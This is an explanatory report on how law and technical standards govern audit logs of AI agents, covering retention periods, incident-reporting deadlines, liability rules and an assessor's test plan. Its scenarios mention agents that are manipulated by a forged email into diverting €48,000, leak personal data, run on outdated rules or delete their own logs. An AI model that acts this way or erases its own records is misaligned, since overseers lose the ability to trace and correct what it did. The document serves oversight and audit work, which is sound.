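Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, which reproduces the text, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation.

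The Act lists specific log fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it doesn't mention delegation chains, policy decisions or rule versions, but a provider could still find it hard to justify omitting them. For example, if an agent that screens job applicants falls back to outdated selection rules, the switch may put applicants at risk, so the agent's log should include the downgrade.

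Article 19 separately requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

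None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Many secondary sources are out of date or imprecise, so a firm should work from the amended Act. Sharif's draft, for instance, gives the old dates and attributes some of the duties to the wrong articles.

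A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. For an agent, a new underlying model or a rewritten prompt might count as a significant change. A supplier that relies on the exemption should keep dated configuration digests and the files they were computed from, because it may have to prove what it changed and when.

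Six months is often too short a retention period for disputes. The firm could delete a record of 12 November 2026 on 12 May 2027, while a customer may have several years to sue. Keeping structured records for longer costs little. The company with a million actions a day would add 730 GB every six months and hold 14.6 TB after ten years. Storing that much would cost about $290 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte. The prompts and emails take up more space and contain more personal data, so they need a shorter retention period.

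Regulators can also extend the retention period for particular companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most agents whose developer also made the underlying model. Under the Omnibus, it may order such a company to keep all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. Companies therefore need a way to suspend scheduled deletion for selected records.

### Record-keeping rules that already apply

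The accounting firm's payments are business transactions, so ordinary bookkeeping law covers their records whether a person or an agent made the payments. German tax law, for example, requires most businesses to keep accounting vouchers for eight years and the books for ten. If the agent's approval entry is the only document that explains a payment, the firm can't treat it as a technical log and delete it after six months.

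Financial companies have stricter duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities. An accounting firm normally isn't one of them, but it may have to meet DORA's requirements under contract if it supplies software services to a bank. The table shows what several current rules require.

| Rule | Who must comply | Retention | Protection of the records |
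|---|---|---|---|
| German Fiscal Code | Businesses that must keep books in Germany | 8 years for most vouchers, 10 for books | Changes must leave the original content ascertainable |
| DORA's technical rules (Delegated Regulation 2024/1774) | EU financial entities | A period the entity sets by purpose | Measures against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access |
| EU investment rules (Delegated Regulation 2017/565) | Investment firms | Generally 5 years | Corrections must be visible, and other alteration impossible |
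| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | 3 or 6 years for most records | Write-once storage or a complete audit trail of changes |
| NIS2's technical rules (Implementing Regulation 2024/2690) | Cloud providers, managed service providers and some other digital companies | A period set in advance | Protection from unauthorised access and changes |

DORA's technical rules also require financial entities to detect failures of their logging systems and to synchronise their clocks with a documented source, so a bank that runs an agent already has a legal reason to use heartbeats. But the rules don't mention agents, so the bank has to decide for itself whether to log a prompt, a held request or a change of model.

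### Reporting an incident on time

A reporting deadline limits how long a company can spend reconstructing an event. The table lists the first deadline under each law and the information the log must provide by then.

| Law | Who reports | First deadline | What the log must yield by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial entities | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Time of detection, a description and the countries affected |
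| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours | Whether an attack is suspected and whether it could affect other countries |
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | 72 hours | What happened, and the approximate number of people and records affected |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Date, description and why the incident qualifies |
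| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, description and why the incident qualifies |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Evidence that the system caused the harm or probably did |

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive, which member states implement through national laws. Accountancy isn't among its sectors, but the manufacture of transport equipment is, and that industry's official classification includes bicycles. If the bicycle maker has at least 50 employees, it may therefore have to report an incident even when the accounting firm holds all the records.

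NIS2 covers significant incidents, including those that could cause severe financial loss. After the forged email diverted €48,000, the bicycle maker would therefore need to know what the agent did and what the attacker could have made it do. The bicycle maker can work that out within a day from records of the agent's permissions and limits, if the firm provides them. The contract should set a deadline for providing these records, such as 12 hours.

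A fuller NIS2 notification is due 72 hours after the company becomes aware of the incident. It must include a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attack. The final report, due a month later, must describe the likely root cause. Investigators can use that month to align the clocks and compare the logs, but the agent's records and the bank's should already be searchable.

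The GDPR is the law most likely to apply to an ordinary agent. If the email sub-agent forwards an employee's sick note to a stranger, the responsible company must notify the privacy regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A log that contains only "email sent" wouldn't show whose data the agent disclosed.

The deadlines generally start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so it should log who opened an alert and when. Suppose an alert arrives at 18:00 on Friday and an employee reads it at 09:00 on Monday. If the 72 hours began on Friday, only nine remain. EU privacy regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, so an unread alert may not start the period. But they also expect prompt investigation, so the organisation would need to explain why nobody read the alert all weekend.

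Some of these periods may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to breaches that pose a high risk. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, has since agreed its position on simplifying data protection and cyber reporting. The 72-hour limit applies until a new regulation takes effect.

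Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But its reporting duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that classifies those systems doesn't apply before December 2027. The more natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until then.

The 15-day limit is the general one, but providers have only ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) includes draft guidance and a reporting template from 26 September 2025, written before the postponement.

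Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can stop a faulty agent, but it shouldn't replace the prompt or model without preserving the old version. The configuration digest then lets the authorities check that the preserved version is the one that was running.

**The American laws** concern much larger harms. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the law, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. New York's law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires the accounting firm to report its €48,000 loss, but the developer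 of its model may need the firm's logs to investigate a wider failure.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits should make missing records easier to notice before an incident, whereas an incident report depends on the developer finding the problem itself.

### Disclosure and the cost of missing evidence

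The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, which covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The bicycle maker therefore can't use it to recover the €48,000 and has to rely on its contract or national liability law.

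Suppose instead that a consumer's personal agent deletes her family photos while tidying her online storage. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a record that the photos vanished minutes after the agent started, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose what it has, the court must presume that the agent was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

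The disclosure duty covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. A manufacturer whose logs expired on schedule before the claim may have nothing left to withhold, so the presumption might not apply. That could reward a company for keeping too little. The directive limits this advantage by letting a court presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Its recitals also treat a product as breaking safety rules if it lacks a legally required logging function. After December 2027, a high-risk agent without the logs required by Article 12 could therefore lead to a presumption of defect as well as a fine.

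A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the manufacturer's liability generally ends ten years after the product reached the market. Six months of logs would cover only a small part of that time.

In the US, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies to any party in a federal civil case, so it covers the logs of ordinary business agents. It concerns electronic records that a party should have preserved because it expected or was involved in litigation. The court can act only if the records were lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nothing can replace them.

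Suppose the bicycle maker threatens to sue in a US court, and the accounting firm forgets to stop the routine deletion of the agent's prompts. If the loss harms the bicycle maker's case, the court may order measures to remedy that harm, such as letting the bicycle maker present evidence about the missing prompts. The court can tell the jury to presume that the prompts were unfavourable to the firm, or decide the case against the firm, only if the firm intended to deprive the bicycle maker of them, and even gross carelessness doesn't meet that test.

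The rule doesn't apply if the parties can still get a complete copy from the model provider, or if the firm deleted the records on a normal schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. If the agent deleted its own log, a court would presumably look for intent in the people who gave it permission.

Rule 37(e) therefore makes it important to record why data disappeared. A dated retention policy and a record of automatic deletion support an innocent explanation. If an administrator deleted one day's records by hand after the complaint arrived, that suggests intent. The EU directive is stricter in this respect, because withholding evidence can lead to a presumption of defect whatever the motive.

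Courts can override a retention policy. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep new outputs until September. A company that deploys agents should ask its suppliers how they would notify it of such an order, since its customers' data may be stored for longer than the company promised.

### How the duties divide between companies

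The AI Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. The example in the table is an agent that screens job applicants, with a separate company supplying each part.

| Company | Main duties | Records it is likely to control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model for companies that build on it; for the most capable models, report serious incidents to the AI Office | Model inputs and outputs, for a limited time |
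| Supplier of the complete agent and its runtime | Build in logging, keep the logs it controls, report serious incidents and give authorities access to logs on request | All runtime records if it hosts the service, otherwise perhaps only error reports |
| Employer that deploys the agent | Monitor the agent, keep the logs it controls and inform the supplier of incidents | Approvals, local settings and runtime records on its own machines |

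The retention duties apply only to logs under a company's control, which can leave gaps when two companies are involved. If the supplier hosts the runtime and the employer sees only a web page, the supplier controls the detailed log. If the employer later closes its account to change suppliers, it may lose access to that log partway through the six-month retention period. The contract should require an export of the log before the account closes, in a format that preserves the links and signatures.

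The provider of an agent may be the company that builds it rather than the supplier of its runtime. If an employer buys a general runtime, connects a model and builds its own agent to sift CVs, the employer becomes the provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains, and must ensure that the logging meets Article 12. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

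The Omnibus strengthened the position of a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider. The original provider must supply that company with technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that does so anyway has all the provider's duties but no right to this help, so it should check for such an exclusion before buying the runtime.

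Component suppliers must also sign a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. This doesn't apply to free and open-source components, except general-purpose AI models, so a company that uses an open-source recorder must be able to inspect and maintain it without help. National authorities can fine companies that break these cooperation rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

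Supervision can be divided too. A developer that sells an agent based on its own model normally reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while the employer that uses the agent stays under its national authority. Both companies should keep a copy of every report and the log extract it is based on, because the two authorities may otherwise receive different accounts of the same event.

For the accounting firm's ordinary agent, the contract has to set most of these duties. It should specify who keeps each record, for how long, and how quickly each company must hand it over after an incident.

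### Should the law require tamper evidence?

Several current rules protect records from alteration, and US broker-dealers must use write-once storage or an audit trail of every change. None of the laws discussed here mentions hash chains, outside anchors or remote attestation. Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act don't require protection against tampering. A provider could satisfy them with an ordinary database, although the Act's general cybersecurity requirements might lead it to restrict access.

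The best argument for requiring tamper evidence is that the other duties depend on it. A regulator that receives a report within 72 hours has to rely on the company's own log, and can't detect a deleted warning if the company controls the only copy. Outside anchoring costs very little. Large customers can demand it in a contract, but job applicants can't negotiate with the employer that screens them.

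A rule that prescribes a technology can outlast the reasons for it. From 1997, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required broker-dealers to keep electronic records in write-once storage. Firms complained that they were keeping separate archives just to comply, and in 2022 the Commission allowed an audit trail instead. A law that prescribed a particular hash chain could become outdated in the same way, and would make it harder to erase personal data. Falsifying records to obstruct an investigation is already a crime in many countries, but the penalty deters people only if someone can detect the falsification.

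The objections to requiring attestation are stronger. A general requirement would make every company depend on a few chip makers, whose products don't protect against an owner with physical access to the machine. Small firms would also have to pay for expertise that adds little when a bank or customer has its own record of the event.

A better law would prescribe the result and let companies choose the method. For high-risk systems, it could require that an outsider be able to detect whether any record more than a day old has been altered or deleted. Companies could meet that requirement with an anchor, a transparency log or a copy held by an auditor. For decisions that only the operator can observe, courts could presume against an operator that can't show its log is intact, much as they do under the Product Liability Directive when a manufacturer withholds evidence. Operators would then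 have a reason to pay for attestation where it helps them, but the law wouldn't require it across the board.

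## Checking a log against technical standards

Article 12 of the AI Act gives little detail about what a log must contain, so companies and auditors look to technical standards. Two standards on AI logging are in preparation, and auditors already use several general catalogues of security controls. None of them clearly covers everything investigators needed in the invoice cases, so an assessor also has to test the log itself.

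### What conformity proves

A log conforms to a standard if it meets every requirement, which standards normally mark with the word "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation, which a log doesn't have to meet to conform. For example, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 says that log entries "should be timestamped". This wording recommends recording the time but doesn't require it.

A company can declare its own conformity with a standard, let a customer check it, or pay an independent body for a certificate. Even a certificate shows only that an auditor, usually working from a sample, found that the requirements were met at the time of the audit. It doesn't show that any particular entry is true. For example, an entry can follow the required format and still record an unanswered request as "approved".

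The AI Act gives some standards an additional legal effect, called presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, points out that the presumption can be rebutted and that a standard has no special legal status before it is cited. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show in some other way that its logs comply.

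The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 in its request for the standards. That range includes the duty to log events in Article 12, but not the six-month retention periods in Articles 19 and 26. A provider could therefore follow a cited logging standard and still have to prove separately that it keeps its logs long enough.

No logging standard has completed this process yet. The first standard to do so was EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its logs conform.

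The logging standard may be ready only shortly before providers need it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a faster procedure, meant to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. But iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue page with a preview of the draft, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. EN 18286 was cited 94 days after adoption. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard at the start of September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems apply. Smith warns that citation can take years, so providers should base the design of their logs on the Act and not wait for the standard.

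The accounting firm's payment agent isn't high-risk, so the presumption doesn't affect it. The bicycle maker can still require conformity in its contract, as long as the contract names the edition.

### How the two AI logging standards divide the work

Since 1991, the international standards body ISO and its European counterpart CEN have had an agreement that keeps them from developing the same standard twice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the result for logging, where ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects it to the AI Act.

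ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, but it is unclear whether it has since been published. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists the international version as a final draft too. Assessors should check ISO's catalogue before citing a clause, because the freely available text comes from the 2025 draft and the numbering may have changed.

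Under the 2025 draft of **ISO/IEC 24970**, previewed in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, risk determines which events a system must detect and which of those it must log. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing them. Logging must also let a reader trace connections between events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company might use these conditions to leave out the link between the held €48,000 request and the five smaller payments, but it would have to defend that choice in its documentation.

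Where applicable, the documentation must also explain how accurate the timestamps are and what happens when the log's memory is full. An assessor can start by testing these statements. For example, if the agent is supposed to stop when the log is full, the assessor can fill the log and check whether it does.

The draft sorts the triggers for logging into three groups, as the contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) shows:

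- operation, such as user requests, their outcomes and software errors
- automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack or a gradual change in the model's performance
- human oversight.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the draft and lists retries, fallbacks, escalations and recovery steps among the information that logs must capture. This goes further than the IETF formats, none of which has a mandatory field for retries. A fallback entry would also have recorded part of what happened on 19 November, when the enforcement point switched to outdated rules. However, VDE's summary omits the draft's distinction between required and recommended information, so an assessor needs the full text before treating a missing retry entry as a violation.

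Under the draft, a logging component can be part of the AI system or a separate service, and the organisation sets its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity. An agent that writes its own log could therefore satisfy these clauses.

**prEN 18229-1** applies mainly to organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It covers choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the log, and what to tell the deployer. An annex maps the standard to the Act. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) warns on its title page that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. The page headers misprint its number as prEN 18226-1, which may confuse anyone searching for it.

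Its definitions show how its purpose differs from that of an agent audit log. Traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The payment agent's log could meet this definition without naming the person who approved a payment. Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. A company's loss of €48,000 would probably not qualify.

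Two other provisions are more useful for agents. The definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so an unanswered approval request and a missing heartbeat both count as events. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which for some systems could take much longer than six months.

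### What the general control catalogues require

Auditors will probably check AI agents' logs against the catalogues of controls they already use for other systems. The AU family in NIST's SP 800-53 is the most detailed of these. Control AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people or programs involved. The baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems also require further details, which the organisation chooses. NIST's guidance suggests recording the access rule that was applied.

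NIST's AU-10 control requires evidence that a person, or a process acting on a person's behalf, performed a given action. That description fits an AI agent well, although NIST wrote it for ordinary software. Only the baseline for high-impact systems includes AU-10. That baseline also requires cryptographic protection of the log's integrity and a copy of the log on a physically separate system. Another NIST control, AU-16, covers logs that cross company boundaries, but no baseline includes it.

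PCI DSS applies to organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data, so it does not cover the accounting firm's bank transfers. Under Requirement 10 of version 4.0.1, each log entry must record the user's identity, the type of event, the time, the origin, the affected resource and whether the action succeeded. Organisations must keep logs for 12 months, copy them promptly to a central server or another medium that is hard to alter, and use software that detects changes to them.

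Requirement 10 also comes closest to requiring a downgrade record. When a critical security control fails, the organisation must document the failure's cause, start and end, and deal with any security problems that arose during it. This would cover an enforcement point that stopped working, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that kept working with outdated rules.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. The criteria call for companies to monitor and investigate security events but don't specify which fields a log should contain. Each company writes its own controls, so a customer has to read the control descriptions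 and the accountant's tests to find out whether the report covers the agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI in an organisation. Under its control A.6.2.8, the organisation decides in which phases of a system's life to record event logs, but must record them at least while the system is in use. Companies choose which of the standard's controls apply to them and record their reasons in a Statement of Applicability (Snowflake, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*), so a customer should ask for that statement as well as the certificate. The standard has had a European edition since 18 March 2026 (Standards.ie, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). That doesn't give it legal effect under the AI Act, since the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems was EN 18286, which came seven months later (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

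The European telecommunications standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI systems as EN 304 223 (version 2.1.1, December 2025). Under the standard, operators must log system and user actions to help check compliance, investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. The provision doesn't specify which fields to record or how to protect the log.

In February 2026, NIST also began work specifically on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. In the paper, the centre asks how to log agents' actions so that nobody can tamper with the record, and how to link each action to a person's authorization. These are the right questions, but the concept paper contains no requirements that an assessor could check.

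### What each document asks for

"Not in public text" means that the freely readable clauses contain no such requirement, although the paid ones might. "Silent" means that the named requirements don't address the point.

| Document | Agent identity | Delegation | Policy decisions | Downgrades | Tamper evidence | Remote attestation | Independent recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Component identifier | Optional: handoffs between AI systems | Not in public text | Fallbacks and recovery steps | Organisation sets its own integrity requirements | Not in public text | Allowed, not required |
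| prEN 18229-1 (May 2026 draft) | Not in public text | Not in public text | Not in public text | Optional: changes in security status | Clause on log protection, details not public | Not in public text | Not in public text |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU family | Yes | Partly: people's identities across organisations, in no baseline | Outcome; the rule applied if the organisation chooses it | Logging failures (AU-5) | Yes, in the high baseline | Silent | Separate storage, in the high baseline |
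| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | User identity | Silent | Success or failure | Failed security controls, with start, end and cause | Yes | Silent | Copy on a central server or similar |
| SOC 2 | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.8 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
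| ETSI EN 304 223, logging provision | User and system actions | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Nothing in the table clearly requires a delegation chain or remote attestation. The word "attestation" can cause confusion here, because accountants call a SOC 2 report an "attestation report", and companies that handle card data sign an "Attestation of Compliance". Both are statements about an organisation's controls and don't prove which recorder a machine was running.

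A "yes" answer can also be misleading. If four programs share the login "svc-payments", every record contains an identity, and an assessor might accept the field as complete even though the login doesn't show which program acted. The assessor has to ask whether the identity belongs to only one agent.

### Which specifications carry endorsement

The documents in the table come from recognised standards bodies, a government agency or industry organisations. Suppliers sometimes cite agent-specific formats as if they had similar backing, but many of these formats have none.

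The file name of an IETF draft usually shows whether a working group has adopted it. Anyone can submit a draft under their own name, as Sharif did with *Agent Audit Trail*, and the IETF doesn't endorse it by hosting it. If the name begins with "draft-ietf-", a working group has agreed to develop the draft but may still rewrite or abandon it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is now at this stage. An RFC is final, but only some RFCs are standards, and the one on remote attestation is informational.

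Microsoft's specification and AIAM-1 have no standing outside the organisations that publish them, and those organisations can change them at any time. A claim that a product conforms to its maker's specification means only that the product works as the maker intended.

An individual draft can still be useful, and Sharif's is more complete than most, but few people may have checked it. It wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the AI life cycle. That standard covers logging, while the life-cycle standard is ISO/IEC 5338. A supplier that copied the description into a compliance report would misstate what it had complied with.

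### A test for assessors

An assessor can find most of the gaps in the table with a short practical test. The test requires read access to the log, records from outside the firm, and a test system with the same software and settings as the real one. The assessor can check that the settings match by comparing the two systems' configuration digests.

The assessor picks 20 consequential actions, such as payments, at random from the bank's statement, because a sample from the firm's own log would not reveal a payment that the log omits. For each action, someone who didn't build the system has to find the agent, the chain of authority, the person at its start, the policy decision and the version of the rules. If the log gives a job title, the firm must be able to name the person who held the job that day. The assessor then applies the archived rules to the recorded inputs and checks that they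 produce the recorded decision.

A random sample of 20 payments will usually reveal common faults but miss rare ones. If 10% of payments have a defective record, the sample will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. If only 1% do, the probability is 18%. Even if all 20 records are sound, the defect rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 records, all sound. A program should therefore check every record for missing fields, leaving the assessor to judge whether the contents make sense.

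The bank's statement won't include requests that the firm's rules stopped, so the assessor should also trace a few denied and held requests from the log.

To test how the log records a policy engine outage, the assessor publishes a new revision of the rules in the test system, then disconnects the policy engine before the enforcement point refreshes its stored copy. The agent then requests three payments: a routine one, one above the approval limit in both revisions, and one that only the new revision forbids. The third is the most informative because the enforcement point may allow it under the old rules. The log should show which revision produced each decision, when the enforcement point started and stopped falling back on its stored copy, who approved the fallback setting, and which payments need review.

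The assessor can repeat the test with the log storage full. If the agent keeps making payments, they must appear in a second log, or the firm has to explain why it accepts the gap in the record.

**Delete a record.** The assessor first gets the latest digest from whoever holds it outside the firm, then works on a copy of the log and restores it after each attempt:

1. Delete a record from the middle. A hash chain should reveal this.
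2. Delete the last record. Only the outside digest, or a count kept elsewhere, will reveal this.
3. Delete a record from the middle, renumber the later records and recalculate their links. In an unsigned log, only the outside digest or count will reveal this.
4. Replace a record with a tombstone that cites an invented erasure request. The verifier should report the tombstone separately, and the firm should be unable to produce the request.

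This shows whether someone can detect a deletion, but not whether the real system allows one. An administrator can test that by trying to delete a harmless record written to the real system for the purpose. If the firm describes its log as attested, the assessor should also change one line of the recorder's code, start the altered recorder in the test system, and check that the verifier rejects it.

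Suppose the accounting firm takes the test and gets these results:

| Test | Result | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 payments | 18 traced completely; two records have no rule version | Make the field mandatory and find out which software wrote the two records |
| Rule server cut off | The log shows the start of the fallback but not its end | Add an end record with the range of payments to review |
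| Log storage full | The agent made one payment without a record | Stop payments until the recorder can write |
| Middle record deleted | Detected | Nothing |
| Last record deleted | Not detected, because the latest outside digest was a day old | Send digests more often |

The firm might have passed a SOC 2 audit with the same log if its written controls didn't mention fallbacks or outside digests. The bicycle maker learns more from these five results, particularly the unrecorded payment, than from the certificate. It should ask for a new test whenever the firm changes the runtime, the recorder or the fallback settings, because any of these changes can undo a repair.
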